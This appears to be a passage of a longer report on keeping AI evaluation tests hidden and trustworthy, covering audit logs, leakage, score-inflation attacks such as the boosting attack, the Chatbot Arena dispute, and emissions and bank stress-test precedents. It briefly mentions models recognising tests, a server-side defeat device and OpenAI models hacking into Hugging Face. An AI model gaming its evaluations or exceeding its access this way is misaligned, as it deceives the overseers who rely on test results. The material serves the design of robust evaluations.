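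As a remedy, Imamura proposes that the people who rely on certificates prescribe the audit they require. In the invented case, the regulator could specify the test's root, the settings, the marking software and the number of attempts before the developer starts. The developer could then not choose an easier test, but it could still put many variants of its model through the prescribed one.

To prevent this, the enclave could start a run only after recording it in a public log. The entry would contain a serial number and hashes of the model, the test and the settings. When the run ended, the enclave would add the score, or a note that the run had failed. If an entry had no result after a reasonable time, outsiders could ask why.

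The log has to make deletions visible. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, nobody can remove an entry without changing the hash of every later one. Anyone who has saved a recent hash will notice the change. Outsiders should also compare their saved hashes with one another, because the log's operator could otherwise show different histories to different people.

Some of the tools for keeping a complete record of test runs already exist. Rajore and colleagues' platform sends results to a public leaderboard after each evaluation. Imamura describes a public ledger, designed by other researchers, that stores signed claims about software and issues receipts for them. He suggests publishing audit certificates there, but the developer would still choose which ones to submit. The record would be complete only if the testing software required a receipt before every run.

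A hidden test makes such a log more useful because the developer can't rehearse without the evaluator's help. If the test were public, the developer could rehearse as often as it liked on its own computers and log only the final attempt. The developer and evaluator might still collude and run the prompts somewhere else. They could also change one comma in the test and log the rehearsals under a different root, so the regulator should ask to see all of the evaluator's recent tests as well as the prescribed one.

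Forged certificates are another risk. Imamura cites researchers who extracted signing keys from current enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. He recommends that a neutral host keep the machine, because a developer with physical access could use a stolen key to sign a score for a test that never ran.

### Judging the test and finding the model

All of these checks would succeed even if the 1,000 prompts were security trivia. Bicakci accepts a similar limit for AI systems that help assess grant applications. His proposed record contains hashes of the application and of the text the model read, along with the model, the scoring rules and the result. An applicant can use it to confirm that the agency used the declared system, but not that the system judged the application fairly.

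If a hacking test consisted of trivia, a security specialist could see that by opening 60 random items. The specialist's opinion would be evidence about the test's validity, but it would be based on experience, not on the proof. Outsiders would also need to know how scores relate to real hacking, which they could not learn even by reading every question.

A certificate also doesn't prove which model customers are using. South and colleagues propose letting a customer challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the certified hash. This checks only the answers that people challenge. If the developer used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, 60 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

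Imamura, like Schnabl and colleagues, would instead have customers use the model inside an enclave, which would link the model to the certificate by the hash of its weights. However, the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or safeguards. Song's commitment therefore also covers the hidden prompts and the rules for choosing each token. To make the certified score apply to the product, a regulator would have to require those settings to match too.

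## How quickly a hidden test is used up

Many checks on a hidden test involve running it again or showing part of it to someone. If the regulator, the rival and several appointed checkers all ask for their own runs, outsiders will have more reason to trust the score of 73 per cent. But each run can reveal something about the 1,000 prompts.

### How a test leaks

The most direct leak is through the API, because the developer's servers receive every prompt and may log it unless the test runs in an enclave. A survey cited by Rajore and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the papers it reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in ways that did not rule out its use in training. In total, researchers sent about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks this way, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them the company trained on.

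Repeating the test on the same model adds little exposure, since the developer already has the prompts. Testing a rival's model for comparison gives the prompts to a second company. If the test is run on models from ten companies, and each company has an independent 5 per cent chance of letting the prompts into its training data, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

People can leak a test too. Any question writer, marker, contractor or appointed checker who reads the prompts could copy them or carelessly paste them into a chatbot. Models with web access or other tools may also come across test material during a run, or search for it.

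Scores are a less obvious leak. A developer that never sees a prompt can still learn from the results of repeated attempts.

### The luckiest of 27 variants

In the invented case, luck alone could raise the best of 27 equal variants from 70 to about 73 per cent. The effect is largest when each variant would get half of all possible questions right. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is then

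√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the best of 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 3.2 points, too high. The developer can then publish a score of 53.2 per cent without having improved the model, even if the questions stay secret.

In practice, variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the expected gain. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the gain falls by half, to 1.6 points. Using four times as many questions would also halve the gain. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) gives the same relationship for language-model leaderboards, where halving the number of tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large.

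That paper also proposes a correction, which estimates how much of each leading score is due to luck by resampling the tasks. To check it, the researchers randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times, chose models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction substantially reduced the average error. To apply a similar correction in the invented case, the evaluator would have to count all 27 variants, including the 26 that the developer doesn't publish.

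### How scores give away the answers

A developer can gain much more by combining its attempts than by choosing the best one. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator returns an exact score each time. The developer could submit any set of answers, then change the first answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the developer would have the whole answer key after about 1,000 submissions.

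*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker method called the boosting attack. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sets kept. With 200 random sets and 1,000 questions, the attacker would keep about 100 sets. Each would get about 51.3 per cent of the questions right, and their majority vote would get about 60 per cent right. The vote would do no better than a coin toss on new questions.

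A developer can do something similar without meaning to, by keeping every change that raises its model's score and dropping the rest. Some of the changes it keeps will help only on those 1,000 questions. Statisticians call a series of attempts adaptive when each one depends on the results of earlier ones. The usual margins of error are valid only if nobody has used the test to design the model, so they don't apply to an adaptive series.

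### Releasing less information

In 2015, two groups of researchers published ways to answer many adaptive attempts without giving away the test. Both methods limit what the developer learns from each attempt.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called a reusable holdout. The evaluator keeps one set of questions hidden and gives the developer another for practice. After each attempt, the evaluator compares the practice score with the hidden score. If the two are close, it returns the practice score, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out exactly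 what it is.

In the invented case, a model might score 75 per cent on the practice prompts and 73 per cent on the hidden ones. With a threshold of 4 points, the evaluator would usually report 75.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method needs no practice set. The evaluator releases a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 points and four attempts score 70, 71, 69 and 74, the developer sees 70, 70, 70 and 74. Another version calculates the margin from how much the new model's results differ from the previous best model's across the questions, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one.

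Counting bits shows why this helps. A score from 0 to 100 reported to a tenth of a point has 1,001 possible values, so 100 scores could carry up to about 1,000 bits, as much information as an answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the evaluator instead says only "improved" or "not improved", and no more than five of the 100 attempts improve, there are about 79 million possible records, which is only about 26 bits. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a one-bit Ladder of this kind for AI agents that do machine-learning research.

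*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) uses similar mathematics for a test that returns only a noisy pass or fail. In the table, k is the number of attempts and n is the number of hidden questions.

| Method | What the developer learns | Limit in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Every score | The error can grow in proportion to √(k/n) |
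| Reusable holdout | The practice score, or a noisy hidden score if the two differ | Keeps to a chosen accuracy for a number of attempts that grows exponentially with n, if those that overfit grow more slowly than n² |
| Ladder | Clear new records | Any number of attempts, with an error of at most the order of (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup> |
| Noisy pass or fail | One bit per attempt | Roughly n² models, but unreliable close to the pass mark |

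These results describe how the limits grow, but they guarantee little for a test of ordinary size. Suppose an evaluator wants 95 per cent confidence that 1,000 answers from a reusable holdout are all within 5 points of the truth, and expects ten attempts to overfit. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues would require about 69 million hidden questions. Writing a new test for every attempt would take only about 2 million questions. For the Ladder, with 1,000 questions and 100 attempts, the proof cannot guarantee an error below about 30 points.

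The proofs cover the worst case, and both methods did much better in experiments. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random features and labelled them by coin toss, so no program could truly be more than 50 per cent accurate. They then built a classifier from the 500 features that looked most useful on both sets. On an ordinary holdout, its measured accuracy was above 63 per cent. When they used the reusable holdout instead, with looser settings than the proof requires, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

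Blum and Hardt tried the boosting attack on 4,000 random labels. Exact scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range that chance would produce. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The ranking hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but not that it was needed, since Kaggle's own scores in that contest were already fairly accurate.

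The guarantees are harder to meet when more parties check the results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts receiving scores. If ten parties each received their own series of scores and shared them, the evaluator would need about ten times as many questions to give the same guarantee.

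### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

Ordinary reuse has often done less damage than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When other researchers collected new images for well-known vision benchmarks, scores shifted but the relative progress of the models mostly held up. Blum and Hardt had suggested one explanation, that researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

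Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection may be weaker for language models, because their benchmarks often report many scores. One user may care most about coding and another about safety, so a model can set a record for one but not the other. More attempts then count as records, and developers learn something from each one. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with only a multiple of log k criteria, the number of questions needed in the worst case can rise from the order of log k to the order of √k.

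They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each attempt used a random rule to choose which of two existing models would answer each prompt. They made 2,048 attempts on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. An attacker could do this without anyone reading the prompts, because software can apply the rule to each prompt as it arrives.

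When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the final combination came first on the reused questions in an average of 48.5 per cent of trials. When it released task-by-task scores for every attempt that no earlier attempt had matched or beaten on every task, the average was 95.2 per cent. The combination never came first on questions the attack had not used, so all these wins were false.

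Requiring a clear improvement helped more when the leaderboard released only overall scores. On HELM Capabilities, one of the four benchmarks, requiring a margin of half a point cut false wins from 56.0 to 8.4 per cent when only overall scores were released, but from 93.2 to just 66.8 per cent with task-by-task scores.

An evaluator would notice 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. Their findings still complicate broad verification. A regulator would want a separate score for each kind of hacking, and outsiders who check the scores want the result for each question, but a developer that receives the same details can use them to tune its next model.

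### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied how selection and unequal access affected the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It examined about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

They found that some providers had tested many variants privately and published only one. Meta's 27 variants all appeared in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main site between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

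Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, without telling the site, to see how much luck could matter. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A provider allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

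Private testing also gives providers more data. Users constantly write new prompts for Chatbot Arena, so there is no fixed test to memorise, but a provider that runs its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, the share of prompts it could have collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

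Arena data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a separate test built to resemble Arena's prompts. Performance on other tasks improved little.

Arena, the site's operator, disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so a gain there does not show the same gain on Chatbot Arena.

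The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing many variants, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 per cent of votes.

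New votes correct for luck, but slowly if the site keeps the old ones. If a model was rated 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 unbiased votes would still leave it about 6.6 points too high. Counting only votes cast after the provider had chosen its variant would remove this bias.

Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that in its first public reply Arena had skipped the main issue, that providers could try dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. In its longer response, Arena says that helping providers find their best model is good. This defence is fair if the chosen variant is better for most purposes, but weaker if it is only better at pleasing the site's voters. Collecting more votes from the same people would not show which is the case.

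Arena announced plans to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and to mark the models it had retired. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to do more, including publishing every private score permanently and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

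### What the remedies cost

Chatbot Arena gets new prompts free from its users, but the evaluator in the invented case has to pay people to write them. The price depends heavily on the subject. If an expert paid $100 an hour took two hours to write and check each question, a test of 1,000 questions would cost $200,000.

| Remedy | New questions | Cost at $200 each | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
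| Limit each developer to three attempts | None | None | Does not stop logging |
| Report rounded scores, or pass and fail | None | None | Hides small but real differences |
| Keep a reserve set for final scores | 1,000 once | $200,000 | Developers may log it when the evaluator uses it |
| Replace a quarter of the test every three months | 1,000 a year | $200,000 a year | Makes scores harder to compare over time |
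| Write a new test for each of 20 models a year | 20,000 a year | $4 million a year | Price, and differences in difficulty |

Limiting attempts is the easiest way to reduce gains from luck. If a developer submits three equally good variants instead of 27, the expected gain in the 50 per cent example falls from 3.2 points to 1.3. The limit must also cover the developer's partners and subsidiaries, or the developer could use their accounts to get more attempts. It need not apply to outsiders repeating the test on a model that has already taken it, since the developer learns little from seeing nearly the same score again.

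**Rounding scores** offers limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the boosting attack still works when scores are rounded as coarsely as 1/√n, which is about 3 points for 1,000 questions. Rounding that coarse would hide most of the developer's lead over its rival. Reporting only pass or fail reveals less and may be enough for the regulator, but the journalist could not use it to compare the two models.

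**A reserve set** keeps the items used during development separate from those used for the final result. Kaggle does this. In the photo-rating contest, it used 3,600 items for the scores that entrants saw during the contest and another 8,400 for the final ranking. The evaluator could do the same by splitting its existing 1,000 prompts in half. The best of 27 variants would then score about 4.5 points too high on the first half, but its score on the second half would not have this bias. The standard error of that final score would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

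Replacing questions is the only remedy in the table that helps once prompts have leaked. School examiners can afford it because so many people take each test. Buchsbaum and colleagues report that the College Board needed only seven versions of the SAT for 1.8 million students in 2017, or one for about every 257,000 students. By contrast, an AI evaluator that spent $200,000 a year on new questions and tested 20 models would spend $10,000 per model.

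The evaluator could spread that cost further by testing on fixed dates, as the SAT does. If every developer's model took the same new test on the same day, no developer could train on the questions first. But a developer that finished its model a week later would have to wait for the next date or release the model without a score, and a regulator might not accept either.

Replacing only part of the test also helps evaluators detect leaks, because they can compare a model's scores on the old and new questions, as MLCommons can with its reserve prompts. The questions they keep let them compare one version of the test with the next.

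Once the evaluator has replaced a question, it can publish the old one with little downside. Outsiders can then check it against the hash from before the test and look for mistakes in the answer key. If the evaluator replaces a quarter of the test every three months, each question will stay secret for a year, and outsiders will see a new batch each time. Developers will also see the published questions, so the new ones need to differ in more than wording.

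Before publishing the hacking test, the evaluator would also have to wait for the software's owners to fix the flaws. It might pay for new questions for years before the public could inspect the old ones.

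## What happened when regulators hid or published their tests

Car and bank regulators had to choose between secret and published tests long before AI evaluators did. Officials measured car emissions with a published procedure, and Volkswagen designed its cars to pass it. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept the details of its bank stress tests secret for years and has now decided to publish them.

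### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

For decades, regulators tested a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds while the wheels turned on rollers. Every manufacturer faced the same test, and any laboratory with the right equipment could repeat it. But engineers could also use the published schedule to work out what a car's sensors would register during a test.

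Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test procedure, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road, it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

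Keeping the speed schedule secret might not have stopped a car's software from recognising a laboratory test, because a car on rollers speeds up and slows down without anyone turning the steering wheel. Hidden AI tests have the same weakness if a model can recognise a test from the style of the prompt.

### Three diesels on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned road tests from West Virginia University. The ICCT expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones because the American limits were stricter, and it was not looking for fraud.

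In 2013 the university's engineers fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
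| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a steep climb |

Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in California's official laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the portable equipment had caused the high readings, and they showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

The engineers had tested three cars and found a large gap, but could not say what caused it. After they published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. Californian officials tested the recalled cars and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, only after regulators had threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 models.

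### Secret tests in America, published road tests in Europe

That same month, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use. An official said the agency would not tell companies what the tests were, only that it would be keeping their cars a bit longer. The published laboratory test remained in force, so companies still knew the limit and the main procedure.

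In January 2017 the EPA also accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The agency said its extra tests had shown higher emissions in normal driving. The company's American arm pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022.

Europe published its new test, which from September 2017 required new types of car to pass a road test with portable analysers as well as a laboratory test. The rules require a drive of 90 to 120 minutes, split about equally between town, country and motorway, and set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style. The tester can choose any route that meets these conditions. The laboratory limit for a diesel is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114. Later rules also let accredited outside laboratories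 test cars already in use.

Emissions on the road fell sharply. In 2014 the ICCT estimated that modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit in real driving. In early 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that, in its tests, diesels approved under the road-test rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide than those approved under the previous stage of the standard.

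Europe therefore has better evidence that cars became cleaner, while the American programme has better evidence that it caught a cheat. Neither case shows how much secrecy itself mattered, because manufacturers were also fitting better pollution controls after the scandal, and Americans buy too few diesel cars for a fair comparison with Europe. Manufacturers can also design a car to stay clean within the published ranges and pollute more outside them.

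Both regulators had stopped relying on one predictable laboratory test. A manufacturer that knows the European rules still doesn't know which route a tester will choose, and the easiest way to pass on every permitted route is to build a car that is clean on most roads.

### What the Federal Reserve kept secret

A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in an imaginary recession. In the 2026 test, American unemployment rises to 10 per cent and house prices fall by about 30 per cent. The Federal Reserve feeds this scenario and each bank's data into its 21 models, which project the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses.

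The result affects how much capital the bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation as

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with each term measured as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank that starts at 12 per cent, falls to 9 per cent and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent needs a buffer of 3.5 per cent on top of its minimum requirement. A model that projects smaller losses therefore saves the bank capital.

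The Federal Reserve published part of the test from the beginning and added more over time:

| | Before 2019 | From 2019 | October 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Published before the results | Published, with more guidance on its design | Draft published for comment each year |
| Models | General description | Key variables and examples of loss rates | Equations, variables and coefficients |
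| Results | Published for each bank | Published for each bank | Published for each bank |

The example loss rates came from made-up loan portfolios. In the first year they covered corporate loans and credit cards, which accounted for roughly half of the projected loan losses in 2018, according to the Federal Reserve (2019). Banks could see how the models treated typical loans but could not recalculate their own results.

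*United They Fall*, a paper on bank risk since the financial crisis, quotes the Federal Reserve's 2017 reasons for withholding the full details of its tests. The Fed said banks might use those details to change their businesses, and their holdings could become more alike, which would leave the whole system more exposed to a single shock.

Suppose a bank moves $50 billion from loans that would lose 6 per cent in a recession to loans that would lose 9 per cent. If the Federal Reserve's model correctly predicts the first loss rate but puts the second at only 4 per cent, the bank's projected losses fall by $1 billion while its true losses rise by $1.5 billion. A bank that can read the model's equations can search for such mistakes. If every large bank exploits the same one, they will all be short of capital in the same recession. The Federal Reserve calls banks' dependence on one set of models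 a "model monoculture".

AI developers that train on the same public benchmark could similarly share a weakness. But bank losses can spread because banks lend to one another and hold the same assets, while one model's wrong answer on a benchmark does not usually make other companies' models worse.

### The case for publishing the models

Banks complained that secret models produced unpredictable and sometimes unfair capital requirements. A bank that doesn't know how a new line of business will affect its requirement may hold back from lending. In December 2024, the banks' trade groups sued the Federal Reserve. Hintze (2026) credits that lawsuit with prompting the proposal to publish the models.

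A separate argument for disclosure is that it lets the public evaluate the tests. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Gonshorowski (2019) argued in *Transparency Still An Important Concern with Dodd–Frank* that without disclosure nobody outside the Federal Reserve could judge whether the tests did any good. In 2025, Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran said the test had not yet faced the "rigorous testing" that disclosure and public comment would provide, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

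Banks could still seek corrections while the Federal Reserve kept its models secret. The Fed cites an appeal that Goldman Sachs won in 2024 as an example of feedback on its revenue model under the old rules. But an appeal depends on a bank noticing that its own result looks wrong. An academic who suspected an error in all the banks' results could not check the equations, because they were secret.

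Michael Barr, a governor who opposed publication, pointed out that the comments may be one-sided, because banks will object when a model overstates their losses but not when it understates them (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). Independent economists could criticize models that understate losses, but they have less money at stake and fewer staff to do the work. Like the banks, OpenAI had a reason to look for errors that hurt its own results, in its case programming tests that wrongly failed its models.

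Averaging the latest two years' results was a simpler remedy for the banks' complaint about volatility, and it did not require publishing anything. If each year's result varied independently, averaging would halve the typical change from one year to the next. The Federal Reserve later adopted this kind of averaging alongside publication.

### What is still unpredictable

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve posted the full documentation of its models and asked for comments. It also proposed two protections against gaming that don't depend on secret equations.

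Under the first, the test would use each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, and the Federal Reserve would publish the draft scenario only after the September date. Banks would know the models in advance, but by the time they saw the scenario it would be too late to rearrange their loans for the test. The drawback is that the tested balance sheet would be three months older.

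The second protection concerns banks with large trading businesses, which are also tested against a sudden, hypothetical market crash. The Federal Reserve applies the crash to whatever the bank held on a particular date, which it had to choose from a five-month window. Banks could temporarily reduce their riskiest holdings to look safer, a practice called window dressing. The proposal widened the window to a year. If every date is equally likely, a bank that looks safe for 30 days has about a 20 per cent chance of covering the chosen date in a five-month window, but about 8 per cent in a one-year window.

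An evaluator could use both ideas by freezing the model version before writing or drawing the questions, and by testing on a date the developer can't predict.

Barr doubted that such measures would be enough. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. He also warned that if publishing a model was a mistake, nobody could "un-disclose" it, at least until the model had changed substantially. An AI evaluator can't take back published questions either, but it can write new ones, whereas the Federal Reserve would have to find a different and equally good way to predict losses on mortgages.

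Publication may also slow changes to models, since the Federal Reserve has promised to answer substantive comments before any major revision. The Fed cites research on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government took over in 2008, as a warning about outdated models. Their regulator had written its stress test into public regulations and failed to keep the model up to date.

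### Where the rule stands

The first test after the proposal had no effect on capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first revise its models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. A one-year delay during a change of system is weak evidence of a lasting problem, but it did leave banks with requirements based on older risks.

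The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital in the June test, despite projected loan losses of more than $708 billion. That test mostly used the 2025 models, so its results are little help in predicting how banks will respond to the new ones.

Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* reports that the Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imaginary market crashes each year, and the one that causes the greater loss will count. Averaging of results will begin in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações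 para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total.

Barr cast the only vote against the reform. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would go further and stop using the test to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would remove much of the reward for gaming the test, but supervisors would need another way to decide how much capital each bank should hold.

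### Whether banks adjusted to the tests

Several studies found that banks changed their behaviour while the models were still secret. *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2021) examined individual loans through 2016 and found that banks cut back on the loans that added most to their stress-test losses. Firms that borrowed from banks with poor results then invested less.

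Another study compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds for testing. These banks should be otherwise similar, so a difference between them probably comes from the test. The tested banks moved out of riskier assets and their lending became more concentrated, according to Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* reports that the most affected banks lent less to small businesses but total small-business lending did not fall, which suggests that other lenders made up the difference. Research by Cornett and colleagues, described in Sahin (2020), found that tested banks also cut their dividends more than untested ones.

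Much of this is what regulators wanted. A bank that makes fewer risky loans and keeps more of its profits is safer, even if it does so only to pass the test. It would be gaming the test if it instead moved into assets that were just as risky but that the models rated as safer. To tell the two apart, researchers need an independent measure of how risky the new assets are.

These studies also show that banks could learn useful information even when the equations were hidden. Banks knew the scenarios in advance and saw their own results every year, so they could learn which loans were expensive. Developers can learn from repeated scores on a hidden test in much the same way.

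But the studies cannot show how much secrecy reduced gaming. None of them compares secret models with published ones, because the Federal Reserve had never published its models in full. Researchers can now compare banks' holdings before and after October 2025 to see whether banks shifted towards assets on which the Federal Reserve's estimates are lower than their own. They would have to account for other changes to capital rules in the same period.

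### Measuring a model in ordinary use

Road tests worked because an outsider could get a Volkswagen and drive it without the manufacturer knowing about each trip or being able to change the car partway through. Banks are harder to measure. Investors can read their accounts, and share prices respond to stress-test results, but only a severe recession would show whether the projected losses were right.

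Among AI models, an open-weight model is most like a car, since anyone can download a copy and test it without the developer's knowledge. A model behind an API is more like a car that never leaves the manufacturer's garage. Outsiders can use it only while the developer watches, and the developer can change it at any time. A defeat device could also run on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't examine it, so it would be hard to find.

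Outsiders can still look for the kind of gap between test results and ordinary use that exposed Volkswagen. In the invented case, a university could write 1,000 new security problems and divide them at random. The evaluator would send half through the account the developer knows it uses for testing, and volunteers would send the other half through ordinary customer accounts with the same settings. If the model solves about 70 per cent of the problems, the two scores will usually differ by no more than about 6 percentage points by chance. A much larger gap would suggest that the developer was treating the evaluator differently. Neither group would need to see the original hidden test.

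The method is less suitable for testing dangerous skills. A customer who asks for hundreds of software attacks may set off the developer's misuse monitoring, so the volunteers might need permission, and asking for it would reveal the test. The method would work better for testing ordinary programming, medical questions or customer service, where the test questions look like other customers' questions.

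Rare failures in AI models are also harder to catch than excess emissions. The Jetta exceeded the limit on every route, so a single drive would have been enough to raise suspicion. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, outsiders would need to send about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They could collect far more requests by asking customers to donate their conversations, but the customers who agreed might not use the model in a typical way.

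When a developer uses a model only inside the company, outsiders can't measure its ordinary use. The model may be doing a great deal of work, such as writing code for its successor, but the records of that work belong to the developer. Outsiders might learn of a problem if the model affected somebody else, as when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, but that is a poor substitute for a test.

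Bank supervision is a better precedent here than car testing. Large banks send the Federal Reserve up to 17 confidential reports a year, including monthly data on individual loans, and the law requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of its stress-test results. An appointed checker with similar access could sample a developer's internal records and compare the model's everyday behaviour with its test scores. The developer could not be allowed to choose which records the checker saw, because it might mislead the checker as Volkswagen misled regulators, giving them false explanations for more than a year.

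If the developer later releases the model and outsiders can confirm that it is the version the checker examined, they can repeat some of the checker's measurements.
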